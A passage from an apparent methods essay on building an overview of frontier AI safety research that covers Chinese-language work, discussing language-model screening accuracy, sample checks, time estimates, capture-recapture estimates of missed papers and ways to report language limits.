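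The subject and the instructions seem to matter more than the age of the model. Huotala and colleagues found larger differences between reviews than between models. Across all the models they compared, the share of relevant papers missed ranged from none in one review to 91% in another. A model can also miss very few relevant papers by accepting almost anything. In the test on 23 medical reviews, only 0.4% to 9.6% of the papers that the models accepted were relevant. People miss papers too, and in a smaller trial from the same study, the best human screener found 77.5% of the relevant ones.

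None of these three tests was designed to measure screening in Chinese. In an earlier test that covered several languages, *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?* (Khraisha and Put, 2023) found that screening by GPT-4, now a very old model, ranged from useless to moderately good in most conditions.

The safest way to use a language model is therefore to have it rank records by likely relevance, and to have a reader of Chinese check a random sample of those it would reject. If the reader checks 100 rejected records and finds none relevant, up to about 3% of all rejected records could still be relevant (at 95% confidence). Among 5,000 rejected records, that would be up to 150 missed papers. Finding none in a sample of 300 would lower the limit to about 1%, or 50 papers.

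A second language model is a weaker check on a translation than a person. In the review *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, two models translated five papers separately, and the reviewers found no important differences. But both models came from the same company, and Huotala and colleagues warn that models share much of their training data and may make the same mistakes.

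The overview should give the date of the search, the databases and terms used, the number of records from each database, and the result of the sample check. It should also list sources the team didn't search, such as WeChat or theses. Many reviews omit basic details about their methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews and found that about 64% did not make clear whether the reviewers had restricted languages or used translation.

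### How much time it takes

Concordia's latest monthly count was 57 papers, or about 680 a year at that rate. If each abstract takes five minutes to read, one person could read a year's worth in about 57 hours, roughly a week and a half of full-time work.

Five minutes per abstract is generous. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) gives an average of 30 seconds for an experienced reviewer, *Human-Comparable Sensitivity of Large Language Models in Identifying Eligible Studies* gives 30 to 60 seconds, and Huotala and colleagues give 89 seconds. At 89 seconds each, the 680 abstracts would take 17 hours. The extra time is for translating abstracts where necessary and looking up the authors' institutions.

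The 57 hours cover only papers that someone has already found. Reviewers often keep 1% to 10% of the abstracts they screen, according to *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*. If the 680 papers were 10% of the search results, the team would screen 6,800 records, which would take about 170 hours at 89 seconds each. If they were 1%, screening would take almost 1,700 hours, and a small team would have to rely on automatic sorting. Reports and standards published outside journals would add to the screening time.

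A team with less time could use Concordia's list unchanged and spend the 57 hours on it. The team would then cover most of the known frontier safety papers but learn little about work that Concordia had missed or excluded.

### Estimating what is still missing

Two lists of the same kind of work can show roughly how much neither has found. Ecologists use this method to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For papers, the formula is:

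total ≈ (list A × list B) ÷ overlap

Suppose list A, from newsletters, has 200 papers and list B, from a database search, has 150, with 60 on both. List A contains 40% of list B's papers (60 of 150). If list B is a fair sample of all the papers, list A should contain about 40% of them, so the total is about 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The two lists together have 290 different papers, which leaves about 210 on neither list. Chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from about 420 to 580.

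The method assumes that being on one list does not make a paper more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when the lists draw on the same sources. If the compilers of both lists read Concordia's newsletter, they will both include the papers it mentions and both miss many that it leaves out. Suppose this raises the overlap from 60 papers to 100. The formula then gives a total of 300, and since the lists now contain 250 different papers, only 50 seem to be missing. The true total is still 500, so 250 are actually missing.

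The newsletters share sources. For instance, *AI Safety in China #26* recommends ChinAI's issue on CAICT's tests. Combining a newsletter with a CNKI search would therefore be better than combining two newsletters. Even databases that cover the same subject can differ considerably. In *Stepped Evidence Coverage for Plant-Derived Adjuncts in Vulvovaginal Candidiasis*, a medical evidence map, about half the records with a digital identifier appeared in only one of the three databases searched.

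The estimate can also be too high. If one list is mostly in English and the other mostly in Chinese, the overlap will be small because the compilers were looking for different things. The overlap will also look too small if the team doesn't notice that an English title on one list and a Chinese title on the other refer to the same paper. The formula leaves out documents that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as a test result that an institute posted only on WeChat.

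### Objections and a cheaper alternative

Cost is a reasonable objection to searching in Chinese, but not to covering English-language papers from Chinese institutions, which need no translation. Teams that review medical research face the same constraint. *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?* reports that few teams writing medical reviews for Cochrane searched Chinese databases, and those that did usually had a colleague at a Chinese institution.

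The same article raises doubts about the credibility of studies that appear only in Chinese databases. An overview team can address this by applying the same quality rule to every source. For example, a team that accepts blog posts from American companies can also include CAICT's reports and mark both as unreviewed.

Token inclusion is harder to prevent. A team might add a few well-known Chinese papers so that its overview looks international, and readers would wrongly assume the team had searched for the rest. Readers could easily spot this if the team published how many Chinese records it found, screened and kept.

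Relying on Concordia alone for papers, laboratories and news would also be risky, because the overview would repeat Concordia's choices, including its decision to leave out research on smaller models. A modest database search would provide a check on Concordia's list and a second list for the estimate.

A team that can do none of this can still say so in the title and abstract, for example by calling its work "a survey of English-language research", since many readers never reach the limitations section. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026), a survey of how language models find and screen literature, included only papers in English. It states this clearly in the body but not in the abstract.

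Another easy step, which Wang and Moody recommend, is to remove papers in other languages during screening instead of filtering them out of the search. The team can then report how many it removed, and other researchers can look at those papers later. Only 38 of the 249 plans took this approach, while 51 used a search filter. A team that takes both steps would still have no excuse for missing papers that Tsinghua or Fudan had published in English.
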